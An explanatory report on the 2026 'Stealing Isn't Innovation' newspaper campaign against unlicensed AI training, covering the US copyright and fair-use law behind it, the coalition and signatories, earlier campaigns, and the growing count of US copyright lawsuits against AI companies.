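# The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" newspaper advertisements and the US copyright lawsuits against AI companies

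## The campaign and the copyright law behind it

"Stealing Isn't Innovation" is the slogan of an advertising campaign against companies that train artificial intelligence on copyrighted work without a licence. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists' groups, unions and media trade bodies, launched it on 22 January 2026. IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reports that it began with the support of nearly 800 individual creators and full-page advertisements in major news outlets. The New York Times was one of those outlets. *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic* (Hogg and Garcia, 2026), which criticises the campaign, points out that the newspaper also openly backed it. At the time, the Times was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for copyright infringement, and dozens of similar suits against AI developers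 were on file in US courts.

### Why training makes copies

A generative AI model, which produces text or pictures on request, is a very large mathematical function. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, gives a simple example in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025). A company that wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget might start with a guess, Sales = 2 × Advertising + 5,000, check it against past figures, and adjust the two numbers until the predictions improve, ending up with something like Sales = 50 × Advertising + 7,500. Engineers call these adjustable numbers parameters, or weights. A modern model has billions of them, which start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps using an enormous number of examples.

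A language model's training examples are passages of text, which software first cuts into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), each with its own number. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely next time. One of the Copyright Office's examples is a sentence from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England"; training on it makes "people" more likely after "there are few". Another is a line from Lemony Snicket's children's novel *The Wide Window* that begins "There are few sights sadder". After enough passages, the weights hold a general model of the language. The training calculation is the same for both novels, even though Snicket's, published in 2000, is still under copyright and anyone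 may copy Austen's, published in 1813.

AI developers want a great deal of text, most of it recent enough that it may still be under copyright. Text scraped from the web made up 82% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Books3, a collection that several developers have used, holds 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers often describe their material as "publicly available", a term that can cover anything on the internet, whether or not the owner agreed to its use.

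Gathering and preparing training data involves copying each work several times. A developer downloads the work, moves it between storage systems, converts it to another format, and puts it into filtered subsets of the data. Before training starts, the developer copies the whole dataset again to faster storage. The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments for its study, including from record labels and AI companies. Most of those who addressed the point agreed, or at least did not dispute, that these steps involve the copyright owner's right to control copying. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo the copying. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the law excuses the copying, and much less about whether it happened.

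Two kinds of copy are more contentious. The first is made during training, when the software loads works in batches that may stay in memory too briefly to count. In a dispute over television recording, a federal appeals court held that a buffer lasting 1.2 seconds was not a copy in the legal sense. The second is any copy contained in the finished model itself. When researchers gave one image model the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a portrait nearly identical to one in its training data. The prompt held only a name, so the picture must have come from the model's weights. But the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the weights of Stable Diffusion, a well-known image model, take up 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up about 80,000, so no compression could fit the whole set into the weights.

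Both observations can be right, because a model may memorise a few works and not the rest. Judges have ruled differently on different facts. In a suit by authors against Meta, the court called it "nonsensical" to treat the company's Llama models as infringing adaptations of the plaintiffs' books, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could reproduce the books. In a suit by artists against Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, a court let a claim about copies inside the model go forward. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks that distinction is correct. It also matters to people other than the original developer, because anyone who downloads a model containing memorised works may be making a new copy of them. People were downloading one version of Llama 3 more than six million times a month.

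### What an owner owns, and how an owner sues

Copyright begins automatically, as soon as an author puts an original work into some lasting form. It covers expression but not ideas or facts, so anyone may repeat the facts in a newspaper's report, though its wording is protected. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* lists the owner's exclusive rights: to reproduce the work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. The owner may also give others permission, called a licence, to do these things.

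The copyright owner is often not the person who made the work. Employers own the copyright in what their employees create on the job, so a newspaper generally owns its staff reporters' articles. Authors can also sign their rights away by contract. This report uses "rightsholder" for whoever owns the copyright, whether that is a novelist who kept her rights or a record company that bought someone else's.

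Infringement means using a work in a way reserved to the copyright owner without permission or a legal excuse. To establish a basic case, a plaintiff must show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. For American works, the owner must also have applied for registration, and received a registration or a refusal, before suing for infringement. Registering early enough also makes the owner eligible for certain kinds of damages and for legal fees.

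A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff makes plausible allegations that the defendant broke the law and asks for a remedy, usually money, an order to stop, or both. The Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government*, updated in October 2026, describes the stages that follow, and the general steps are the same when one company sues another. Most defendants either answer the complaint or file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint fails as a matter of law even if every allegation in it is true. If the judge denies that motion, the case continues, but the plaintiff has not yet proved anything.

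The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and provide witnesses to answer questions under oath. This stage probably matters more than usual in AI cases, since outsiders can often only guess what a developer trained on. Once the evidence is in, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the important facts are undisputed and the law favours that side. The judge may grant it on some claims and not others. Any remaining claims go to trial, and in most kinds of civil case either party can choose to have a jury. The plaintiff has to show only that the defendant is more likely than not responsible for the harm, according to the U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The parties can settle at any point, and many do, which ends their dispute without resolving the legal question.

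The loser can appeal, normally to a panel of three judges, who accept the trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong and look mainly at whether it applied the law correctly. People outside the case may offer their views in an amicus brief. The losing side there can petition the Supreme Court, which receives some 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and takes 50 to 80. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the year to June 2026 the median federal civil case that went to trial took 33.7 months to get there, and the median appeal took just over ten months. At that pace, a suit would take more than three and a half years to produce an appellate ruling.

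### Fair use

The legal excuse on which AI developers chiefly rely is fair use. It began as a doctrine that judges made up, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. It allows some copying without permission and without payment. A court must weigh four factors. Take a newspaper critic who quotes one paragraph of a new novel in a review:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The critic quotes in order to comment, which helps. The newspaper is a business, which counts somewhat the other way.
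2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects imaginative writing more strongly than factual writing, so the fact that the book is a novel weighs against the critic.
3. The amount used, in relation to the whole. One paragraph out of 300 pages is very little, unless it happens to be the heart of the book.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Nobody reads a review in place of the novel. A savage notice may well hurt sales, but the law does not count that as harm, because the review has put readers off the book without standing in for it.

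The critic is safe, but nearly every factor would weigh against the newspaper if it had printed the entire first chapter as weekend reading, without comment or payment. The U.S. Copyright Office's *More Information on Fair Use* stresses that no number of words is always allowed. Courts have sometimes excused copying a whole work and sometimes condemned copying a small part. They also do not add up the factors like a score.

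Much of the argument under the first factor is about whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, and does not substitute for the original. In 2023 the Supreme Court made this harder to show. Andy Warhol had based a screenprint of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and decades later Warhol's foundation licensed the print to a magazine. Although Warhol had plainly changed the picture, the Court found that the licensing served substantially the same purpose as the photograph, and held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith. Justice Gorsuch added that hanging the same print in a nonprofit museum might be judged differently. Fair use therefore depends on how a work is used in each case, so the same copy can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another.

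Fair use is also a defence. The owner proves the copying, and then the burden passes to the defendant to justify it.

### The coalition

The Human Artistry Campaign launched with more than 40 member organisations on 16 March 2023 at SXSW, the festival in Austin, Texas, about four months after ChatGPT appeared. The members listed in *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023), from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), include the RIAA itself, which represents record companies; SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters; the Authors Guild; the Association of American Publishers; the News Media Alliance, a trade body for news publishers; and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The coalition also wanted control over the use of people's voices and likenesses, which helps explain why the players' unions of professional baseball,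 American football and ice hockey joined. About two-thirds of the founding members came from the music business. This fits the account in Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) that the US record industry instigated the campaign and the wider media and entertainment industries then backed it.

By January 2026, the campaign's advertisements described it as a global coalition of more than 180 groups. *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" Anti-AI Copyright Propaganda Ad Campaign* (2026), a hostile blog post from C4SIF, reproduces the description.

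The founding members agreed on seven principles. Five are fairly general: technology has long helped artists and AI will too; people will continue to need work by humans; copyright should protect human creativity, not machine output; developers should keep full records of what they train on and label what their systems generate; and creators should have a say in policy. The other two concern the present dispute directly. The coalition says that "the use of copyrighted works requires permission from the copyright owner", including works that went into any existing model a developer builds on. It also says that "Governments should not create new copyright or other IP exemptions" that let developers use creators' work without permission or payment.

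The sentence about permission makes sense as a demand, but it is too strong as a statement of American law. Fair use allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission, and the lawsuits are about whether training is one of them. How much the stand against new exemptions matters also depends on how the courts rule. If training is already fair use, AI companies hardly need an exemption, and if it is not, an exemption would take away something valuable that rightsholders now have.

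Hogg and Garcia, who work at the Foundation for American Innovation and at Public Knowledge, distrust the coalition for other reasons. They call the RIAA and the Authors Guild "copyright maximalists" and argue that such groups favour rules that benefit labels and publishers first. Their best example is from 2007, when Universal Music, an RIAA member, had YouTube take down a 29-second home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. This is decent evidence of how record companies have used copyright, but much weaker evidence about a photographers' association or an actors' union, whose members mostly want to be asked and paid.

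All these groups advertised in newspapers in January 2026 because they were worried about Congress. Before the launch, the organisers warned supporters that some members of Congress were considering proposals to exempt AI training from copyright, in a message that appears in the Writers Guild of Ireland's *Human Artistry Campaign* (2026). The organisers wrote that more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, had helped defeat a similar move in Britain, and that Americans could do the same.

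The worry had some basis. In September 2025, Tech Policy Press' *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright* had argued for writing a fair-use exemption for training into the statute, and opponents had already written to the Senate Judiciary Committee asking it to reject any "blanket exemption". Such a law would be worse for rightsholders than losing a lawsuit, because each developer that claims fair use has to defend its own copying on its own facts, while Congress could relieve all developers of that burden at once. Yet the advertisement named no bill and contained no request to Congress, as Hogg and Garcia noticed. That part of the case appeared in the message to supporters.

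## The advertisements: what they said, where they ran and who signed

The advertisement consisted of a slogan and about 130 words of text. *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign*, an article on the photography news site PetaPixel, shows the artwork, with "STEALING ISN'T INNOVATION" in large black letters over a background of handwritten signatures. The only colour is in the last word, where the letters A and I are blue.

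### The text

The coalition opened by writing that "America's creative community is the envy of the world" and brings jobs, growth and exports. It gave no figures and did not mention beauty or self-expression. It probably began with the economy because advocates of a copyright exemption for AI training argue that the United States needs one to keep its lead in the technology, and the organisers wanted the national interest on their side.

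The organisers made the argument at more length in their launch statement, which appears in *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026) in Allegro, the magazine of a New York musicians' union. They reasoned that if AI companies can take creators' work without paying and use it to make competing products, creators will earn less and produce less. Developers will then run short of new human material and have to train on the output of other models, which will make their own models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. On this view, AI companies that refuse to pay are damaging their own supply of training material. The argument is coherent, but it depends on how far creators' output would drop, and the organisers gave no evidence of that. They predicted "a world without original human creations", with no news, art, films or music. A newspaper that cannot pay its reporters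 may well close, but songs seem safer because plenty of people write them without being paid.

After discussing the economy, the coalition wrote that some of the biggest technology companies were using creators' work "without authorization or regard for copyright law". The lack of authorization is hard to deny, because developers have copied a great deal of work without asking. Whether they also disregarded copyright law is the subject of the lawsuits. The coalition named no company and did not use the words "training", "fair use" or "piracy" in its text.

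Hogg and Garcia objected to this vagueness and asked what exactly the theft was. It might be scraping public web pages, which raises questions about consent and access, or training models, which is a question of fair use. It might also be the output, in which case it matters how often a model reproduces protected work. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

This criticism of the advertisement is fair, but it is weaker as a criticism of the campaign, because the organisers explained elsewhere what they meant. In their launch statement they complained of "illegal mass harvesting of copyrighted works" to build AI. They told supporters even more plainly, in a notice that the Writers Guild of Ireland passed on, that AI systems should not train on unlicensed material.

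The next lines, which many press reports quoted, read: "Stealing our work is not innovation. It's not progress. It's theft". "Theft" is the most disputed word, because copyright infringement and stealing are different legal wrongs. "Our" is also imprecise, because the actors and musicians who complain of theft often don't hold the rights to the work.

The text ends by recommending licensing. "A better way exists", the coalition wrote, and it said some AI companies had already found it by signing licensing deals and partnerships with the owners of the material they wanted. With licences, it argued, "It is possible to have it all", meaning both rapid progress in AI and respect for creators' rights. The coalition did not name those companies, or say what a licence should cost or how owners and artists should divide the money. It also did not mention the dispute over that division. Complete Music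 Update noted that groups representing musicians have criticised the major record companies for secrecy about their deals with Suno and Udio, two companies whose AI models generate songs.

In the launch statement, the organisers added that creators must "retain the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether". They presumably meant that an artist may refuse every offer of a licence. But the wording was awkward, because "opt-out" is also the usual name for a much weaker rule, under which developers may use any work unless its owner has objected. Under the coalition's own founding principles, developers should get permission first.

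The C4SIF blogger, who opposes copyright and patents in general, took the blue letters to mean that the coalition wanted to kill AI. The same post compares the coalition to Don Fanucci, the neighbourhood extortionist in *The Godfather Part II* who demands a cut from young thieves ("wet my beak"). These readings conflict somewhat, because an extortionist needs his victims to stay in business. The second is closer to the text, in which the coalition asks for payment and does not oppose AI as such. Whether that is extortion depends on whether the developers owe the money, which is for the courts to decide.

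A second message, which PetaPixel also quoted, was more openly political. It begins "Big Tech is trying to change the law so they can keep stealing", and calls this "un-American" and "theft on a grand scale". The complaint about Congress was therefore public from the start, although it was not in the Times text. If the companies must change the law to carry on, they are presumably breaking it now, but that was still in dispute in January 2026. The companies could reply that they wanted a statute to settle the question sooner than dozens of lawsuits would.

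### Where the advertisements ran

The campaign went public on Thursday, 22 January 2026. *Human Artistry Campaign launches advocacy effort* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, puts the official statement at 16:09 GMT (11:09 a.m. in New York).

The New York Times carried the advertisement that day. According to IP CloseUp's *Celeb and Other Creators Denounce A.I. Theft*, a blog post that strongly supports the campaign, the advertisements started on page one, continued through the edition and reappeared periodically afterwards, including on the front page. The Writers Guild of Ireland, however, had promised a "full spread" in the Times, and *Stealing isn't innovation!* (2026), from the German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht, mentions a full-page advertisement.

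The accounts are compatible if the Times ran a small advertisement on its front page and a large one inside. A full-page advertisement on the front page would have left no room for news. IP CloseUp may also have partly meant the newspaper's website, since its post refers to readers who "do not click through" to the coalition's principles. The Times also ran the advertisement in its daily news email, where the C4SIF blogger saw it.

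The Times is the only newspaper identified in the following accounts. The Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, told its members on launch day that they would find the same message in "certain newspapers" and at the local bus station. In the launch statement, the organisers referred to "major news outlets". Neither named one. The Irish and German notices both describe the campaign as a partnership with the Times "and other media", but their wording is so similar that both probably came from the organisers' own announcement, so they should count as a single source.

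On the day of the launch, creators posted a banner of television static to their social media accounts. The Authors Guild called it a "visual traffic jam" and invited members to "join the jam". Moiya McTier, the coalition's senior adviser, said the static represented a future that would be "bland and devoid of human creativity" if AI developers carried on as they were.

Nobody has published what the advertisements cost or who paid for them. IP CloseUp states that the Human Artistry Campaign placed the advertisement, and that it is unclear how much of the cost of the space the Times covered. This implies that the newspaper covered some of it, which is a guess, though it seems likely given the talk of partnership and the statement by the publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, that the Times was supporting the campaign. It matters who paid, because a newspaper that gives a page to a pressure group, rather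 than selling it at the normal rate, is making a donation.

### Who signed

Reports of the number of signatories range from 700 to over 1,000, mostly because the list was growing. The organisers had been collecting names before the launch, and PetaPixel reported more than 700. TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech* says the number rose from 700 to more than 800 during that Thursday, and IPWatchdog reported nearly 800 the same day. Hogg and Garcia gave a figure of nearly 1,000 on 20 February. IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* (2026), an opinion piece defending the campaign, put it at over 1,000 on 11 March.

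The March figure is not quite comparable with the others because it includes organisations as well as people. According to the same piece, the Copyright Alliance, a supporting group, represents more than two million individual creators. These creators belong to or work with organisations it represents, and they did not sign anything.

The best-known signatories were the actors Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett, Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Kristen Bell. Vince Gilligan, who created the television series *Breaking Bad*, and the filmmaker Salomon Ligthelm also signed. The musicians included Bonnie Raitt, Chaka Khan, Cyndi Lauper, Questlove, the country singers Jason Aldean and Jason Isbell, and all four original members of R.E.M. The writers included the novelists George Saunders, Jonathan Franzen and Jodi Picoult, the biographers Kai Bird and Stacy Schiff, and Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff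 in a lawsuit against Anthropic. Two professional bodies, the American Society of Media Photographers and Professional Photographers of America, backed the photographers. Initiative Urheberrecht's list also includes Maureen Dowd, a columnist at the Times.

The list shows that objections to unlicensed training extend well beyond the record companies that started the coalition, and into several arts. Supporters made much of it, and *Musicians 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign Launches*, on the music-business site Hypebot, treats it as proof of "total industry unity". It can't prove that, because it records only the people who agreed, and nobody knows how many the organisers approached or how many refused. The signatories are also disproportionately famous, with agents and lawyers, and could probably negotiate a licence. A session guitarist or a jobbing illustrator may feel the same way about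 AI and still want quite different terms. An anonymous reader objected more bluntly under the March article that the number of people who want something has no bearing on whether they have a right to it.

### Two earlier campaigns

Several prominent British newspapers had run a similar campaign, "Make It Fair", in February 2025. TechSpot describes it as a set of bold front-page statements against AI training on copyrighted material without a licence. The newspapers sponsored the campaign themselves and asked readers to support legal protection for creative work. Their target was the government more than the AI companies. Britain was then considering a copyright exemption for AI training, which the American organisers later credited musicians with helping to defeat. The British slogan was also much milder, because it implied unfairness without alleging a crime.

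The American version followed in April 2025 and was harsher. The News/Media Alliance, the publishers' trade body and a member of the Human Artistry Campaign, called it "Support Responsible AI". The advertisements were red and white, with headlines such as "Stop AI Theft", "Keep Watch on AI" and "AI Steals from You Too". The line "Stealing is un-American" ran along the bottom, followed by an appeal to press Washington to make the technology companies pay. The Times, the Washington Post, the Guardian, the Atlantic and Vox Media took part.

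WNA News' *Alliance campaign ads about AI theft now available* (2025) explains the campaign to newspapers that might want to join. The Alliance prepared advertisements in several sizes with different pictures and messages, and each paper could choose which to run, if any. Digital versions linked to a campaign website with more specific actions for readers to take, and print versions carried its address. The Alliance asked papers that used the advertisements to tell it by email so that it could keep count. Each paper presumably gave up little more than the space on its own pages.

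The Alliance's staff linked the timing to rumours in Washington that the Trump administration might act to give AI companies news content for free. OpenAI and Google had also written to the government some weeks earlier about what their models should be allowed to do, according to a Verge report quoted in beSpacific's *Major publishers call on the US government to 'Stop AI Theft'*.

News/Media Alliance's *News Media Publishers Run Coordinated Ad Campaign Urging Washington to Protect Content* lists three demands: a requirement that AI companies pay creators fairly, a rule that AI-generated content must show its sources, and action against monopolies that use coercive practices. The publishers also said that when an AI product answers a question using a newspaper's reporting, the reader may never visit the newspaper, which then loses the advertising and subscription money. The 2026 text does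 not mention this harm.

The Times had already printed the accusation of stealing nine months before "Stealing Isn't Innovation", and the later campaign's second message reused the word "un-American". The main change was in who was speaking. In 2025, publishers asked readers to lobby for a policy that would pay publishers. In 2026, the speakers were creators including Bonnie Raitt and Scarlett Johansson, and they asked readers only to agree with them: "The following creators all agree. Do you?" The organisers may have thought that the public likes singers better than newspaper companies, which is probably true. But the message was vaguer, because the Times page in January 2026, unlike the 2025 advertisements, did not tell readers whom to contact or what to ask for.

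### Effects on readers and lawmakers

There is no good evidence that any of these advertisements changed a reader's mind or a lawmaker's vote. Neither the coalition nor the Times appears to have published a poll, a count of responses or the number of people who saw the page. The only figure for "Support Responsible AI" is that hundreds of publications took part, which measures effort rather than effect. MediaPost's *Stop The Steal*, a commentary in an advertising trade publication, calls public opinion the one weapon that publishers have besides the courts, but nobody seems to have tested whether the advertisements changed it.

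The signatures are the closest evidence of a public response, and their rise from 700 to over 1,000 in seven weeks shows that the campaign kept attracting people. However, most signatories were creators, who had their own reasons to agree. Two bloggers recorded their reactions as ordinary readers, and both reactions fit views they already held. The C4SIF blogger, who already opposed copyright, was annoyed. The Celebitchy blogger already wished that AI would go away, and approved of the campaign in *Celebrities including Scarlett Johansson & Cate Blanchett support anti-AI campaign*.

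The campaign provoked people who work on policy. Hogg and Garcia wrote an essay about it, and the March article in IPWatchdog mocked them for writing 1,300 words about a three-word slogan. Much of that exchange was about the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital copies of people's voices and faces, which the advertisement does not mention.

None of the campaign's supporters or critics identified a member of Congress who had changed position because of the advertisements. Such a change would be hard to attribute to a page in the Times, since the same groups were also lobbying and some were suing. The organisers' claim that musicians' protests stalled the exemption in Britain has the same weakness, because newspapers were campaigning against it too. The organisers also had an interest in crediting musicians, since they were trying to recruit more of them.

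## How many lawsuits there were, and who brought them

On the day the campaign began, Euronews' *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett among 800 artists calling AI training 'theft'* (2026) reported around 60 ongoing US lawsuits by creators and rightsholders against AI companies. A week earlier, the most detailed public list had reached 74. The law professor Edward Lee keeps this fast-growing list on the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

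| Date | US suits on Lee's list |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 46 |
| 16 September 2025 | 51 |
| 5 December 2025 | 65 |
| 15 January 2026 | 74 |
| 7 February 2026 | 80 |
| 10 March 2026 | 90 |
| 5 April 2026 | 100 |
| Early May 2026 | 105 |
| 19 July 2026 | 128 |
| 8 October 2026 | 148 |

Euronews gave no source for its figure, which agrees with the total of 60 in Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* and is close to Lee's early-December total of 65. Euronews may have relied on one of these counts for its January article, but nothing shows that it did.

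### Why the totals differ

Nobody keeps an official register of AI copyright suits, so anyone counting them has to decide what qualifies as a single suit, a copyright claim and an AI company.

Lee counts every case that someone files, even if a judge later combines it with others. The total therefore depends partly on how lawyers and judges divide disputes into cases. The journalist John Carreyrou and other authors sued several AI companies together. A court then split off the part against OpenAI, and Lee's total rose by one although nobody had a new grievance. In January 2026 the publishers Cengage and Hachette asked to join an existing class action against Google (a suit that a few named people bring on behalf of many others in the same position). Joining it would not have raised the total. By July, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Latest U.S. Map of Copyright Suits v. AI companies. Total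 = 128* (2026) listed a separate suit called Hachette Book Group v. Google.

The number of suits is a poor guide to the number of plaintiffs. Ted Entertainment, a company that makes YouTube videos, had brought seven suits by April 2026, and each counts separately toward the total. Copyhype (2026) reported that nearly 400 local newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft in June, which apparently added only one suit.

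Counts also differ in whether they include suits that have ended. Lee's headline number covers every suit ever filed, while Euronews wrote of "ongoing" cases. By mid-September 2025, plaintiffs had filed 50 suits and dropped only three, leaving 47. Very few of those had produced a ruling on the main question. In mid-February 2026, Chat GPT Is Eating the World showed 107 suits on its world map and reported only seven known decisions on AI training.

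It also isn't always clear which suits count as copyright suits. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Updated Master Chart of Copyright, DMCA, and other claims in suits* (2026) leaves out Reddit v. Anthropic, Chegg v. Google and Penske Media v. Google. All three are about companies taking material from websites, but the plaintiffs made no copyright claim. The chart includes David Greene v. Google, although its claims rest on state law, because Google moved the case to federal court by arguing that federal law overrides them. Lee planned to remove the case from the chart if the judge sent it back to state court.

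But the list has always included some suits that don't claim ordinary infringement. An earlier version of the chart, from December 2025, puts six of 64 suits in that group. Most of them rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law that protects certain things attached to a work as well as the work itself. The news site The Intercept, for instance, accused OpenAI and Microsoft of removing "copyright management information", such as authors' names and titles, from its articles.

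The total also depends on which defendants count as AI companies. The oldest suit on Lee's list dates from May 2020, long before ChatGPT. Thomson Reuters accused Ross Intelligence of copying its summaries of court decisions to train a legal search tool, which did not generate text. Lee also includes suits against Anna's Archive, a pirate site that distributes books and music, presumably because AI developers have used such sites. Two of the thirteen suits he added between mid-June and mid-July 2026 have individual executives as lead defendants. They are listed as Narayen and Nadella, the names of men who have led Adobe and Microsoft.

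These choices explain much of the gap between Lee's count and the lower totals from the Copyright Alliance, the rightsholders' group that supports the campaign. The Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from January 2026* put the total at around 75, when Lee's count was about to reach 80. One of the extra suits on Lee's list was the record companies' case against Anna's Archive, which the Alliance reported as piracy news and not as an AI case. Another, Youngblood v. Meta, began on 4 February, after the month the Alliance was covering. Lee also counted a third, Youngblood v. NVIDIA, although the plaintiff dropped it on 3 February.

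Some totals cover the whole world. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos. Total = 112* (2026) lists 112 suits, with 85 in the United States and 27 elsewhere. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Updated World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI (Sept. 11 2025)* (2025) gives a total of 71 in its heading but 70 in the text underneath.

### From 74 to about 60

A reader can work out how many separate disputes between owners of creative work and AI developers were still open in mid-January 2026 by starting with Lee's figure of 74 and taking three steps.

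1. Remove the suits that the plaintiffs had dropped. Lee's master list marks three: Millette v. Google, Millette v. NVIDIA and Brave Software v. News Corp. That leaves 71.
2. Remove two suits about scraping, meaning the automatic copying of web pages. In Google v. SerpApi, an AI developer is the plaintiff. In Reddit v. SerpApi, the plaintiff is a website whose users wrote the posts. That leaves 69.
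3. Count the combined litigation against OpenAI as one dispute. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, a dozen similar cases went to a single judge in Manhattan in April 2025. Counting twelve as one takes away eleven, which leaves 58.

So a reasonable person could count about 60 from a list of 74 without disputing any entry. This illustrates the method but doesn't show where the figure in the press came from.

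Small changes to these steps also change the count. Reddit sued Perplexity, an AI company, along with SerpApi, so that suit could arguably stay in. The OpenAI litigation had grown by January, and Lee's master list assigns 14 suits to it, which would lower the count to 56. If twelve suits against OpenAI are one dispute, the four class actions by authors against Meta, which a judge in San Francisco also combined, should be one as well, lowering the count by another three.

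### Who sued

Lee's list of 5 December 2025 gives enough detail to sort its 65 suits by plaintiff. Writers brought at least 23 of them, and newspapers, magazines and news sites brought 12. Musicians and music companies brought seven, film companies four, YouTube creators four, and visual artists and a picture agency three. The other 12 were brought by a mix of plaintiffs, including programmers, voice actors, Encyclopaedia Britannica, and an adult film company that accuses Meta of downloading its videos through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

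Writers have filed the most lawsuits, partly because they began early and partly because most of their cases are proposed class actions. This lets a few novelists sue on behalf of thousands of others, and several groups of writers can bring almost the same case against the same company. A judge has to approve the class before the suit can bind anyone beyond the named plaintiffs. By December 2025, only one judge had approved a class in an AI copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic.

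Bird v. Microsoft is a typical example. Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography of Robert Oppenheimer that the 2023 film was based on, sued with Jia Tolentino, Simon Winchester and other authors over Megatron, a Microsoft language model. They accuse Microsoft of infringing their copyrights by downloading their books from pirated sources and, separately, by training on copies of them. Lee's list dates the suit to June 2024, but the court's case number starts with 25, so the year must be 2025. The case went to Sidney Stein, the judge in the combined OpenAI litigation, and by December it was on hold until that litigation moved forward.

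News publishers complain about lost readers as well as copying. In November 2025, nine regional publishers that MediaNews Group owns or manages sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California Newspaper Partnership v. Microsoft. They argued that AI products built on their reporting deprive their sites of traffic, advertising and subscriptions. They asked for more than ten billion dollars, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and called that sum "a pittance" compared with what AI companies make from such work.

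The music companies first sued over lyrics. In October 2023, publishers led by Universal Music Group sued Anthropic in Concord Music Group v. Anthropic, alleging that the company had copied their song lyrics to build its chatbot Claude and that Claude reproduced them for users. They asked for $75 million. In June 2024, record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio over sound recordings. By the end of 2025, two of the three big labels, Universal and Warner, had settled with Udio, and Warner had also settled with Suno. By then, independent musicians who had no part in those deals were suing both companies.

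Film studios sued later than other plaintiffs, and with a different emphasis. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, which Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* describes as the major studios' first move against an AI company. Their complaint included dozens of Midjourney-generated pictures of Marvel, Star Wars and other characters. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) says the studios also object to training but put more weight on the model's output. Infringement in the output is probably easier to prove, because anyone with a subscription can ask for a picture of a famous character and check the result.

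Illustrators had sued Midjourney two and a half years earlier, in January 2023. In Andersen v. Stability AI, Sarah Andersen and other artists accuse Stability AI, Midjourney and others of training image models on their work without permission. They later added a claim that Midjourney used artists' names commercially in a way that falsely suggested the artists endorsed the product. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let that claim and the copyright claims go ahead but dismissed the claims about removing copyright information.

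The newest large group of plaintiffs is YouTube creators. In Ted Entertainment v. NVIDIA, a November 2025 lawsuit, three of them accuse the chipmaker of scraping their videos to train Cosmos, a video model. By June 2026 academic publishers were suing too, according to Information is Beautiful's *Who's Suing Whom in AI?* (2026). Elsevier and others sued Meta, for example.

### Whom they sued, and where

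OpenAI has always been the main target. Lee's September 2025 map showed about 15 US suits against it, when the national total was 49. In June 2026, Information is Beautiful counted 24 lawsuits against OpenAI, 14 against Meta, ten against Microsoft, nine against Anthropic and seven against NVIDIA. These counts overlap because many plaintiffs sue OpenAI and Microsoft together, and the counts may include a few suits that aren't about copyright.

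During 2025 the defendants also became more varied. Authors sued Apple in September, Salesforce in October and Adobe in December, and none of those companies is mainly known for its AI models. By early 2026 the defendants included Snap, Runway AI, Cerebras and Together Computer. Black (2026), in *More Class Actions Filed Against AI Companies for Copyright Infringement*, described "a raft" of companies facing such suits in California. Some of them had probably made themselves easier to sue by saying which public datasets they used, because it is harder to write a complaint about a developer that discloses nothing.

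Dow Jones, Britannica, the Chicago Tribune and The New York Times have all brought a different kind of suit against Perplexity, over how its product answers questions. The product fetches web pages when a user asks a question and gives them to a language model to use in its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The plaintiffs object to the copying that occurs each time the system collects an article and each time it repeats the article's wording to a user. A ruling that training is lawful wouldn't necessarily settle those cases.

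Two courts had most of the 65 suits in December 2025. Plaintiffs had filed 31 in the Northern District of California, which covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, and 21 in the Southern District of New York, which covers Manhattan. Four were in Los Angeles, three in Delaware, two each in Massachusetts and northern Illinois, and one each in Colorado and Montana. These locations mostly match where the industries are based, with many AI developers around San Francisco, many publishers in New York and the film studios in Los Angeles.

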